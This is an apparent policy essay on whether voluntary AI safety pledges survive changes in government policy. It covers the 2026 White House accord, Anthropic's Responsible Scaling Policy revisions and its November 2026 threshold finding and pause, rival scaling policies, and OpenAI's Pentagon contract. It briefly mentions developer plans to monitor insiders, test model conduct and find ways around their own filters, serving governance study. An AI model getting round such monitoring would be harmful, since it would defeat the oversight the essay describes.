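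Zuckerberg gave a reason for the modest content when he described the text as a start and an accord "that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). A joint pledge can rarely go further than its least willing signatory will accept. This one had to be acceptable to both Amodei, who had been urging the industry to slow down, and Huang, whose company makes most of its money from selling AI chips.

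The 2026 wording is better in one way, because companies don't have to work out whether some regulation has already released them, as they did under the 2023 wording. The text mentions possible future laws, but Mascellino reports that the companies committed to the measures regardless. The legal status is otherwise the same as before, and no agency or court can penalize a company for ignoring the accord.

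Follow-up has been faster than in 2023. On October 4 Trump announced a task force to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on dates for four goals of what the news site Semafor calls a "nonbinding accord" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The deadline for hiring outside auditors is December 31, and those for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

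Outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, so by early January they should be able to tell whether the accord has changed anything. It will take longer to learn whether the audits matter. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, outside certification made no discernible difference to emissions. The dates also depend on a task force that the president created within a week of the signing and could dissolve just as quickly.

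### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, sponsored a further pledge on November 9, 2026. Ten companies joined it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The pledge set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

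In 2023 the companies had promised a testing program, with outside experts, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The Paris wording is weaker, because a company that skips a test can say that it didn't consider the test appropriate. But the sponsorship is stronger, because no single election can remove all six governments. A new French president, for example, could not release a company from a promise it had also made to Canada.

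| Pledge | Sponsor | Companies | Outside checks | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | One government | 16 by July 2024 | Outside experts help attack major new models | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Two host governments | 16 at the start | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Framework due by February 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | One government | 6 | An outside auditor assesses the company's controls | None at signing; auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
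| Paris Call, 2026 | Six governments | 10 | Testing "where appropriate" | None |

### How a banking alliance came apart

AI pledges are too recent to show what happens over a full political cycle, but a climate pledge by banks has been through one. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, sponsored by the United Nations. Members promised to cut the emissions they finance, such as those of the oil and steel companies they lend to, to net zero by 2050. Each bank had to set its own 2030 targets and report on them every year. Membership eventually passed 140, including the six largest American banks.

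Republican officials in the United States attacked the alliance as a possible violation of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six American members. In late November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, arguing that the firms had used climate groups to push coal companies into cutting production. The banks were not defendants, but their lawyers could see from the complaint that they might face similar claims.

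Trump had won the election three weeks before the suit. Goldman Sachs left the alliance on December 6, Wells Fargo on December 20, Citigroup and Bank of America on December 31, Morgan Stanley on January 2 and JPMorgan on January 7. All six left before Trump took office, so the new administration had not yet changed any rules.

Canada's largest banks left later in January, and several Japanese banks in March. In April the remaining members voted to relax the alliance's main rule, so that banks could align their lending with limiting global warming to "well below" 2°C instead of 1.5°C. HSBC still left in July, followed by Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. On October 3, 2025, after another vote, the alliance shut down but left its guidance online.

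It's hard to separate the banks' reasons for leaving. The American banks had reason to fear lawsuits and losing business with Republican states. The British and Swiss banks faced less of that pressure at home, and Barclays's explanation suggests that the earlier exits were a reason to go. The main advantage of a joint pledge is that it's easier to keep while competitors share it, but this also means it gets harder to keep each time one of them leaves.

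### Whether the banks' own targets survived

Most of the departing American banks said they would keep working toward their own climate goals, and at first they left their published targets in place. Wells Fargo kept its targets for about ten weeks, then dropped its 2050 goal for financed emissions and its interim 2030 targets at the end of February 2025. It said the conditions it had counted on, including public policy, had not materialized.

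Membership had not fully protected the targets either. Morgan Stanley loosened its 2030 targets in October 2024, while still a member, and HSBC announced a review of its own targets in February 2025, five months before leaving. Still, the banks' targets often outlived the alliance, at least on paper, because each bank had published them under its own name and would have had to retract them publicly.

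The banks' written targets may have had less effect than they seemed to. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending by banks inside and outside the alliance. Members did not cut credit to the polluting industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and they did not increase their financing of renewable energy. A target can easily survive a change of government if it affects few loans.

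An AI developer should copy any promise it makes jointly into its own published policy, with its own dates. If the group then dissolves, the promise remains in that policy, and the company would have to remove it publicly.

### What rivals may lawfully promise each other

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only when two or more parties agree, so a developer can decide alone to delay a model for three months without violating it. Five developers that agree to delay their models for three months may violate it, because they have jointly reduced what customers can buy. A company that violates Section 1 can face criminal fines of up to $100 million, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

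Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety is not automatically one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is bad for the public.

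That reasoning is a problem for AI developers because the usual argument for a joint pause is that competition is making them careless. A joint promise to test models or hire an auditor is much safer legally. Each company still decides what to sell and when, and customers may gain from better information. Companies can usually share warnings about security flaws too, as long as they don't discuss prices or release dates.

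Antitrust law may help explain why the 2026 accord is mostly about procedure. Free Press Journal reports that the accord followed public calls from company leaders to slow down frontier development, yet none of its four layers does so. The companies may have disagreed about slowing down, but even if all six had wanted to, signing an agreement to do it would have been a legal risk.

Companies that make a joint pledge at a president's invitation can still face antitrust liability. In the 1930s, major oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). It held that officials could not grant immunity through tacit approval, and that even formal approval under the 1933 recovery law would have ended when that law did. An AI developer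 could face the same problem if it relied on one administration's encouragement and the next administration considered the pledge a cartel.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used for his reporting rules, offers a safer route. Under section 708, companies can make a government-sponsored voluntary agreement and gain a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. Officials can terminate the agreement, so a pledge that depends on this defense will last only as long as the government keeps the agreement in place.

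Without such protection, developers can still coordinate on how they test and report, while each sets its own limits on what it will release. Each developer then has to make the promises most likely to cost money, such as holding back a finished model, separately.

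## Conditional and unconditional promises in scaling policies

A developer that promises on its own to hold back a dangerous model must decide whether the promise still applies if a rival releases a similar one. It can promise to wait whatever its rivals do, or it can make the promise depend on them. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, hardly mentioned rivals. Under the policy in force in December 2026, the company must delay a model only if its competitors meet certain conditions.

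### The parts of a promise

A promise in a scaling policy has up to four parts. The trigger is the event or measured ability that brings a duty into force, and the duty is what the developer must then do. A release clause lets the developer lower or drop the duty in stated circumstances. A fallback is what the developer still owes if it uses the release clause or can't perform the duty. Every scaling promise is conditional on its trigger. Here, an unconditional promise is one without a release clause, so neither a rival nor a government can change what the developer owes once its model reaches the trigger.

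Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons, as it stood in 2025, had most of these parts. The trigger was a model that could significantly help people with a basic science education to make such weapons. The duty was to apply a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included stronger security for the model's weights and filters to block dangerous answers. If the company couldn't get the package ready in time, the fallback was quicker measures that gave the same assurance, or else withdrawing the model.

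In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had passed the threshold. It kept this promise even though federal policy had loosened four months earlier, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This was not a hard test, since Anthropic (2026) described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable in its own review of the policy. The company had also narrowed the duty eight days before it took effect. According to the change log, a revision dated May 14 removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee planning a theft, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a single theft was less likely to lead to this.

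### From an implied pause to a clause about rivals

In version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that following its safety levels implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The one exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defense. Even then, the company would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

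Under that text, Anthropic would still have had to pause even if Congress or a president had withdrawn every AI rule in the country and rivals had cut their safeguards the next day. The exception for a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe would not have covered an American competitor that saved money on testing.

Version 2, from October 2024, kept what the change log calls "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But Anthropic added a much wider release clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It argued that its own model would by then add little to the total risk. If it did so, the company would acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including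 its own, and would invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

This clause made the promise depend indirectly on government policy. If a rule were repealed, a rival might respond by dropping its safeguards, and that could release Anthropic from the promise even though the repeal itself would not. The fallback would also be weakest after rules were relaxed, because Anthropic would be asking for regulation from a government that had just decided against it. The clause gave the company a lot of discretion, since it set no standard of proof for what the rival had done and no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards.

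### Version 3 and the end of the general pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, divided the old promise in two. One column of its main table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the next lists what it thinks the whole industry should do at each level of capability. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

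Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both described in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research itself:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
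- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If competitors are close behind and careless, neither situation applies, and Anthropic has no obligation to delay. Relaxing government policy makes this case more likely.

If Anthropic judges that AI systems such as its own are creating high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation. This resembles the fallback in version 2 but adds a regular schedule, with a risk report promised every three to six months.

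| Version | When Anthropic must delay a model | What ends the duty | What it still owes | Effect of a relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | Models have outgrown the safeguards for their safety level | An extreme emergency | Consultation with governments and a public case | None; the delay applies even if rivals carry on |
| 2 (October 2024) | A model has passed a threshold without the required safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | An admission of the overall risk and a push for US regulation | None at first; the duty weakens if a rival drops its safeguards |
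| 3 (February 2026) | A highly capable model exists or is imminent, and Anthropic is clearly ahead or all such rivals are demonstrably safe | Loss of the lead, or protections that match the rivals' | The company's own plans, plus published risk reports | The duty survives only if Anthropic is far ahead or rivals stay careful without a rule |

Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover. This clarified that Anthropic was free to pause but did not require it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated the policy's web page on December 2.

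### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do collectively. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

This argument is a weaker reason for the rewrite than it seems, because the footnote in version 2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without any. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3 that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped a duty in advance, when it could have waited and set that duty aside once the need came.

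The other reasons in Anthropic's announcement explain more. One is that some of the higher-level requirements might have been impossible to meet. RAND, a research institute, has described five levels of security for model weights. It considers the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable governments, "currently not possible" for a company to reach without help from national security agencies. A promise to wait for such protections might have meant waiting indefinitely. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

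The triggers were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

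Anthropic also no longer expected the government to step in soon. In 2023 it had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments to require safeguards from all developers. By 2026 it saw an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which safety had little support at the federal level. The change in federal policy therefore helped end the pause commitment, though no official had asked Anthropic to drop it.

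Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, also argued in a personal post defending the rewrite that if declaring a threshold reached means stopping work, everyone at the company has a reason to find that the model falls just short. Because the tests are ambiguous, this pressure could influence even honest testers. A policy with milder consequences could produce more truthful findings.

This argument is serious because a severe duty is useless if nobody admits that its trigger has been reached. But it doesn't necessarily justify removing the duty. A developer could instead give the decision about the trigger to someone who wouldn't lose money if it had been reached.

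### The case against the change

Critics' first objection was that people had been told something different. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which recommended such policies to people who wanted AI development to stop. Some of those people probably supported the company or went to work for it partly because they thought the pause was binding. Anthropic described its policy as a living document and published each change, but readers who know that a policy can change may still expect its central promise to stay.

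Rivals may also follow Anthropic in weakening their policies. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first RSP in 2023. If its example influenced them then, its retreat could influence them now, and a competitor that wants to weaken its own policy can point out that the company best known for safety did so first.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its stock market debut in November, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. Their main complaint was that Anthropic was using AI to build more capable AI, so the change to the RSP was at most part of the cause. Still, a company that has withdrawn such a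 promise will find it harder to persuade people to trust the next one.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave Anthropic's rewrite a mixed verdict, and that seems right. Outsiders now get more information, including the company's own view of how far it falls short of what it recommends for everyone, but they have less reason to expect it to stop if the gap is large. A regulator or journalist can use the information to pressure Anthropic, which makes careless conduct more damaging to its reputation. Under version 2, they could also have accused it of breaking its word.

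In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic kept its two narrow promises about military use despite heavy pressure from the Pentagon, but dropped a broad promise that nobody was pressing it to drop. The narrow promises were much easier to keep in one respect, because refusing to allow a use doesn't require a test that may be ambiguous or a technology that may not exist.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

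In the April 2025 version of its scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

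OpenAI's clause is better drafted than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2 because it sets a standard of proof and a minimum. However, the minimum depends on what competitors do. After relaxing its requirements, OpenAI could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of its least careful serious competitor. If that competitor had a similar clause and responded by lowering its own safeguards, both companies could keep lowering theirs.

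The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not say what evidence about other developers it would require, promise to announce a change, or name minimum safeguards that it would keep. If the government relaxed its rules and a few competitors dropped their protections as a result, Google DeepMind could do the same without contradicting anything it had published.

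OpenAI's clause applies the duty unless the company can show that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's version 3 requires delay only if the company can show that its rivals are behaving well or are far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which may be most of the time. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

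Suppose a developer can establish the facts about its rivals in 30% (an invented figure) of the cases where a dangerous model is ready. Under OpenAI's design, the duty holds in at least the other 70% of cases, compared with at most 30% for the duty to delay under Anthropic's. A developer that wants its promise to survive a relaxation of government policy should make the duty the default and require evidence to lift it.

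Few developers have promised to pause in terms specific enough to check. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capability at which they would stop development. By that measure, Anthropic's rewrite brought the company closer to its competitors' existing practice.

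### The November 2026 threshold finding

The first serious test of version 3 came nine months after it took effect. On November 10, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated November 9 on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

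There are two ways to meet the threshold. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing. Or AI progress could double in speed, with automated research plausibly a major cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two normal years of progress in one, which is a demanding standard because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. A doubled year brings a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement.

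Anthropic had trouble settling on this definition. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The company reworked the test in April and again in July, when it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much. A developer that can reword a trigger while approaching it has a good deal of control over when its duty begins, even if every change is sensible.

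The evidence was also very close to the threshold. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Outsiders can't check the November finding in the same way, because it depends on forecasts Anthropic has kept private.

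This case gives Karnofsky's argument reasonable support. Anthropic declared a threshold reached based on expectations, before it attributed the crossing to any single model and while the measured evidence was still arguable. If crossing the threshold had required a pause, Anthropic would have had strong reasons to wait for clearer data. But the declaration appeared in a document in which the law penalizes companies for misleading investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's lawyers may have contributed as much to its candor as the policy's design did.

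### What the company owed after the finding

Very little changed on November 10. For this threshold, Anthropic's table lists mostly activities under the company's own plans, and mostly results that a developer should be able to demonstrate under its recommendations for the industry.

| Subject | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Complete ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even with state-backed attackers |
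| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems | A strong argument that even insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, can't use the models to cause a catastrophe |
| The models' own conduct | Carry out systematic tests of how its models behave | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
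| Misuse by customers | Get better at finding ways around its filters than all the participants in its reward program for outsiders | A strong argument that no users will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |

Anthropic can do everything in the middle column and still fail to achieve what is in the right-hand one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for finding ways around its filters on October 6, five weeks before the finding and almost three months before its own deadline. This supports setting achievable goals with dates. However, reaching the threshold did not trigger this duty, because Anthropic had been working on it since February.

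The duty to delay probably didn't apply either. To be clearly in the lead, Anthropic would need evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but Amodei wrote later that month that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". The other situation in which the duty applies requires strong evidence that all the close competitors have catastrophic risk under control. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

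Version 2 would have required much more. After a finding that AI research was accelerating dramatically, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards to train or deploy the models concerned, unless it used the clause about rivals. If it used that clause, it would have had to say publicly that it was lowering its standards, and why.

### A pause that no rule required

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive announced several separate measures, which some news reports ran together:

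- The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.
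- It would try out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before using that model for research on its successors.

Version 3.4 includes none of these measures. Its closest requirement is to keep classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first generation. The release pause goes further, since Amodei's reason was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The policy's table also has no threshold for hacking, one of the dangers Johnson cites as a reason for the delay. In his paragraph on the training delay, reposted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called the decision proactive and did not mention the threshold finding.

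A defender of flexible promises could reasonably point out that Anthropic gave up a rigid commitment to pause in February and then paused in November, over problems its policy had not anticipated. A rule written in 2023 might have stopped the wrong model for the wrong reason, or let this one through. The delay also seems to have put Anthropic at some disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race.

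It is less clear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had been circulating all weekend. But if investors did welcome the delay, the company had a commercial reason for it, and the pause shows less about what it would do if pausing meant a real loss.

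The timing is a bigger problem for judging whether flexible promises outlast changes in policy. By late November the threat of regulation was growing. Johnson describes a midterm election shaped in part by a backlash against AI, after which the new Democratic majority in the House was expected to make AI regulation a priority. Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements predicts that companies will do more when the threat of regulation grows. A pause under those conditions is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do after the government relaxed its policy.

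No one else can rely on the pause either, because it will end when Anthropic considers its classifiers good enough, and the company has not published a test for that. Amodei said he might extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied" by January, but he still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable". Under version 2, such a delay would have lasted until the safeguards met a written standard, and outsiders could have complained if it ended too soon.

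In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes does not. Customers and regulators need to know in advance which it will do. Others doubt that the measures are large enough to matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

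On balance, the November measures support the claim that a company can act well without being obliged to, but not the claim that flexible promises are reliable, because Anthropic wasn't acting on a promise. The pause would have been better evidence of reliability if the company had first written down when it would pause and then followed through.

### Turning the pause into a promise

Amodei hopes to "formalize" these steps over time. The 14-day wait would be the easiest to turn into a commitment. It has a fairly clear trigger, the end of training for a model that advances the frontier, and an evaluator working inside the company could verify compliance by checking the dates. It also places little burden on the developer, which makes it likely to survive a relaxation of the policy but limits what it can achieve. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly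 more powerful models, and a developer would find it much harder to wait that long if its rivals did not.

The release pause would need a better trigger, and pretraining loss is one possibility. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it, among other measurements, to set limits on themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure generally means a more capable model. Each developer would commit not to go below a given figure until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. In response, Anthropic published its own loss figures over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

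A limit of this kind avoids some of the trouble with Anthropic's thresholds. Loss is a number developers already record, so there is less room to argue about whether a model has exceeded the limit than with "dramatic acceleration". Developers could also adopt the limits individually, which carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down together. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within its loss limit and still make a model far more dangerous in that stage, so the promise would need another trigger based on measurements of the finished model.

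## Contract terms that try to fix the law as it stood at signing

A developer can rewrite its own scaling policy at will but needs the customer's consent to change a signed contract, so a contract looks like a better place for a promise that has to outlast a change in policy. But a contract with a government may define the promise by pointing to laws and policies that the same government can change. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dealt with this problem in its Pentagon contract by tying the contract to the rules in force at signing.

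### Changing and fixed references

Suppose a lease requires a tenant to follow the city's fire code. If the city later requires sprinklers, the tenant has to install them, and if it stops requiring smoke alarms, the tenant can take them down. The lease refers to the law as it changes, which lawyers call an ambulatory reference. The landlord could instead attach the 2023 fire code to the lease and require the tenant to follow that version until the lease ends. This is a fixed reference, and the tenant would have to keep the smoke alarms even if the city stopped requiring them.

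A contract term that fixes the law at a date protects well against a later relaxation but much less against a new prohibition. If the city bans the type of alarm that the 2023 code required, for example, the tenant can't keep the promise without breaking the law.

### OpenAI's contract, phrase by phrase

OpenAI reached its deal with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks with the department had collapsed over similar limits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the department agreed with the company's safety principles and "reflects them in law and policy". The next day, OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes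 automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The contract's main grant lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", as long as the use is consistent with the relevant law, the Pentagon's operational needs and established protocols for safety and oversight. This wording appears to refer to the law as it changes, so if a use becomes lawful in 2027, the contract would permit it from then on without an amendment. The Pentagon also decides what its operations require and writes many of its own protocols.

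The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It's doubtful that any such requirement existed even on the day of signing. The main policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is a looser standard than human control. A commander who decides when and where to launch a weapon may have exercised judgment even if nobody approves each target. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that people widely misunderstood the original 2012 version, and that many inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons.

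A defense official was more reassuring in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But that describes a practice, which the military can change without changing any rule.

Only the next sentence of the contract includes a date, which is OpenAI's best evidence that the contract fixed any rule as it stood at signing. The sentence cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023" and says that, "per" this directive, AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous tests under realistic conditions before the military deploys it.

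The original surveillance clause mostly lists existing law. The Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, its own directives and Executive Order 12333. That order governs intelligence gathering, and a president can amend it alone. The Pentagon also may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that these authorities have rarely prevented large-scale surveillance. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one of them.

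After public criticism, the two sides added stronger language on March 2. The new terms bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, and the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The government considers such purchases legal, so this time the contract seems to restrict the Pentagon more than the law does.

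Laperruque found two gaps in the new language. First, the military usually describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental, so it may not count as "deliberate". US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, and if 1% of them were American, it acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans. Second, the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds, and an AI model's work would be searching and sorting.

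The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. Those agencies would need a new agreement, which OpenAI and the Pentagon could sign at any time. The two parties negotiated the March 2 changes in only a few days, and they could weaken the contract just as quickly.

| Term in the published extracts | Kind of reference | Likely effect if the government relaxes its rules |
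|---|---|---|
| "All lawful purposes" | Changing | Newly lawful uses become permitted uses |
| Limit on directing autonomous weapons | Changing | The limit shrinks with the rules that require human control |
| Testing under the directive of January 25, 2023 | Arguably fixed | The 2023 testing duty may continue |
| Surveillance clause of February | Changing | The clause follows the new rules |
| Surveillance clause of March 2 | Mostly a standard of its own | Deliberate tracking probably stays off limits |

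### Whether the contract locks in the 2023 rules

OpenAI has claimed that its contract with the Pentagon refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep to current standards even if the rules change. Someone on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use. She replied that the company had "intended it to mean" the law at signing.

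Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract's wording doesn't fix the law as it stood at signing. They think a court would read "lawful" as lawful at the time someone acts, and that the dated sentence only describes what the directive requires without making those requirements part of the contract. They also note that lawyers who want to freeze the law write a freezing clause, which would be pointless if an ordinary reference to law had the same effect.

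Several lawyers they quote agree. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that beyond obeying the law, the only real restriction on the department is its own policy, which it can change "whenever it wants". Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who commented on Anthropic's dispute, increasingly thought that the terms did not substantively restrict the Pentagon. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, that most of what follows "all lawful use" is "window dressing".

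They are right about most of the contract. OpenAI's intention doesn't help it much, because courts look for the meaning both sides expressed and give little weight to one side's explanation on social media after signing.

The argument that the dated sentence fixes the directive's version is stronger than Howard and Versweyveld allow. Courts try to give every term some effect, and the date would have none if later versions of the directive applied instead. Federal contracts also routinely list standard clauses by number, month and year, and the listed version normally governs even after officials revise the clause. But those contracts expressly incorporate the clauses, whereas the sentence in OpenAI's contract has only the word "per". And if OpenAI won this argument, it would have locked in a duty to test weapons before deploying them, but not a requirement that a human decide to fire, which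 is what most people would take its red line to mean.

### An overdue directive and an unpublished contract

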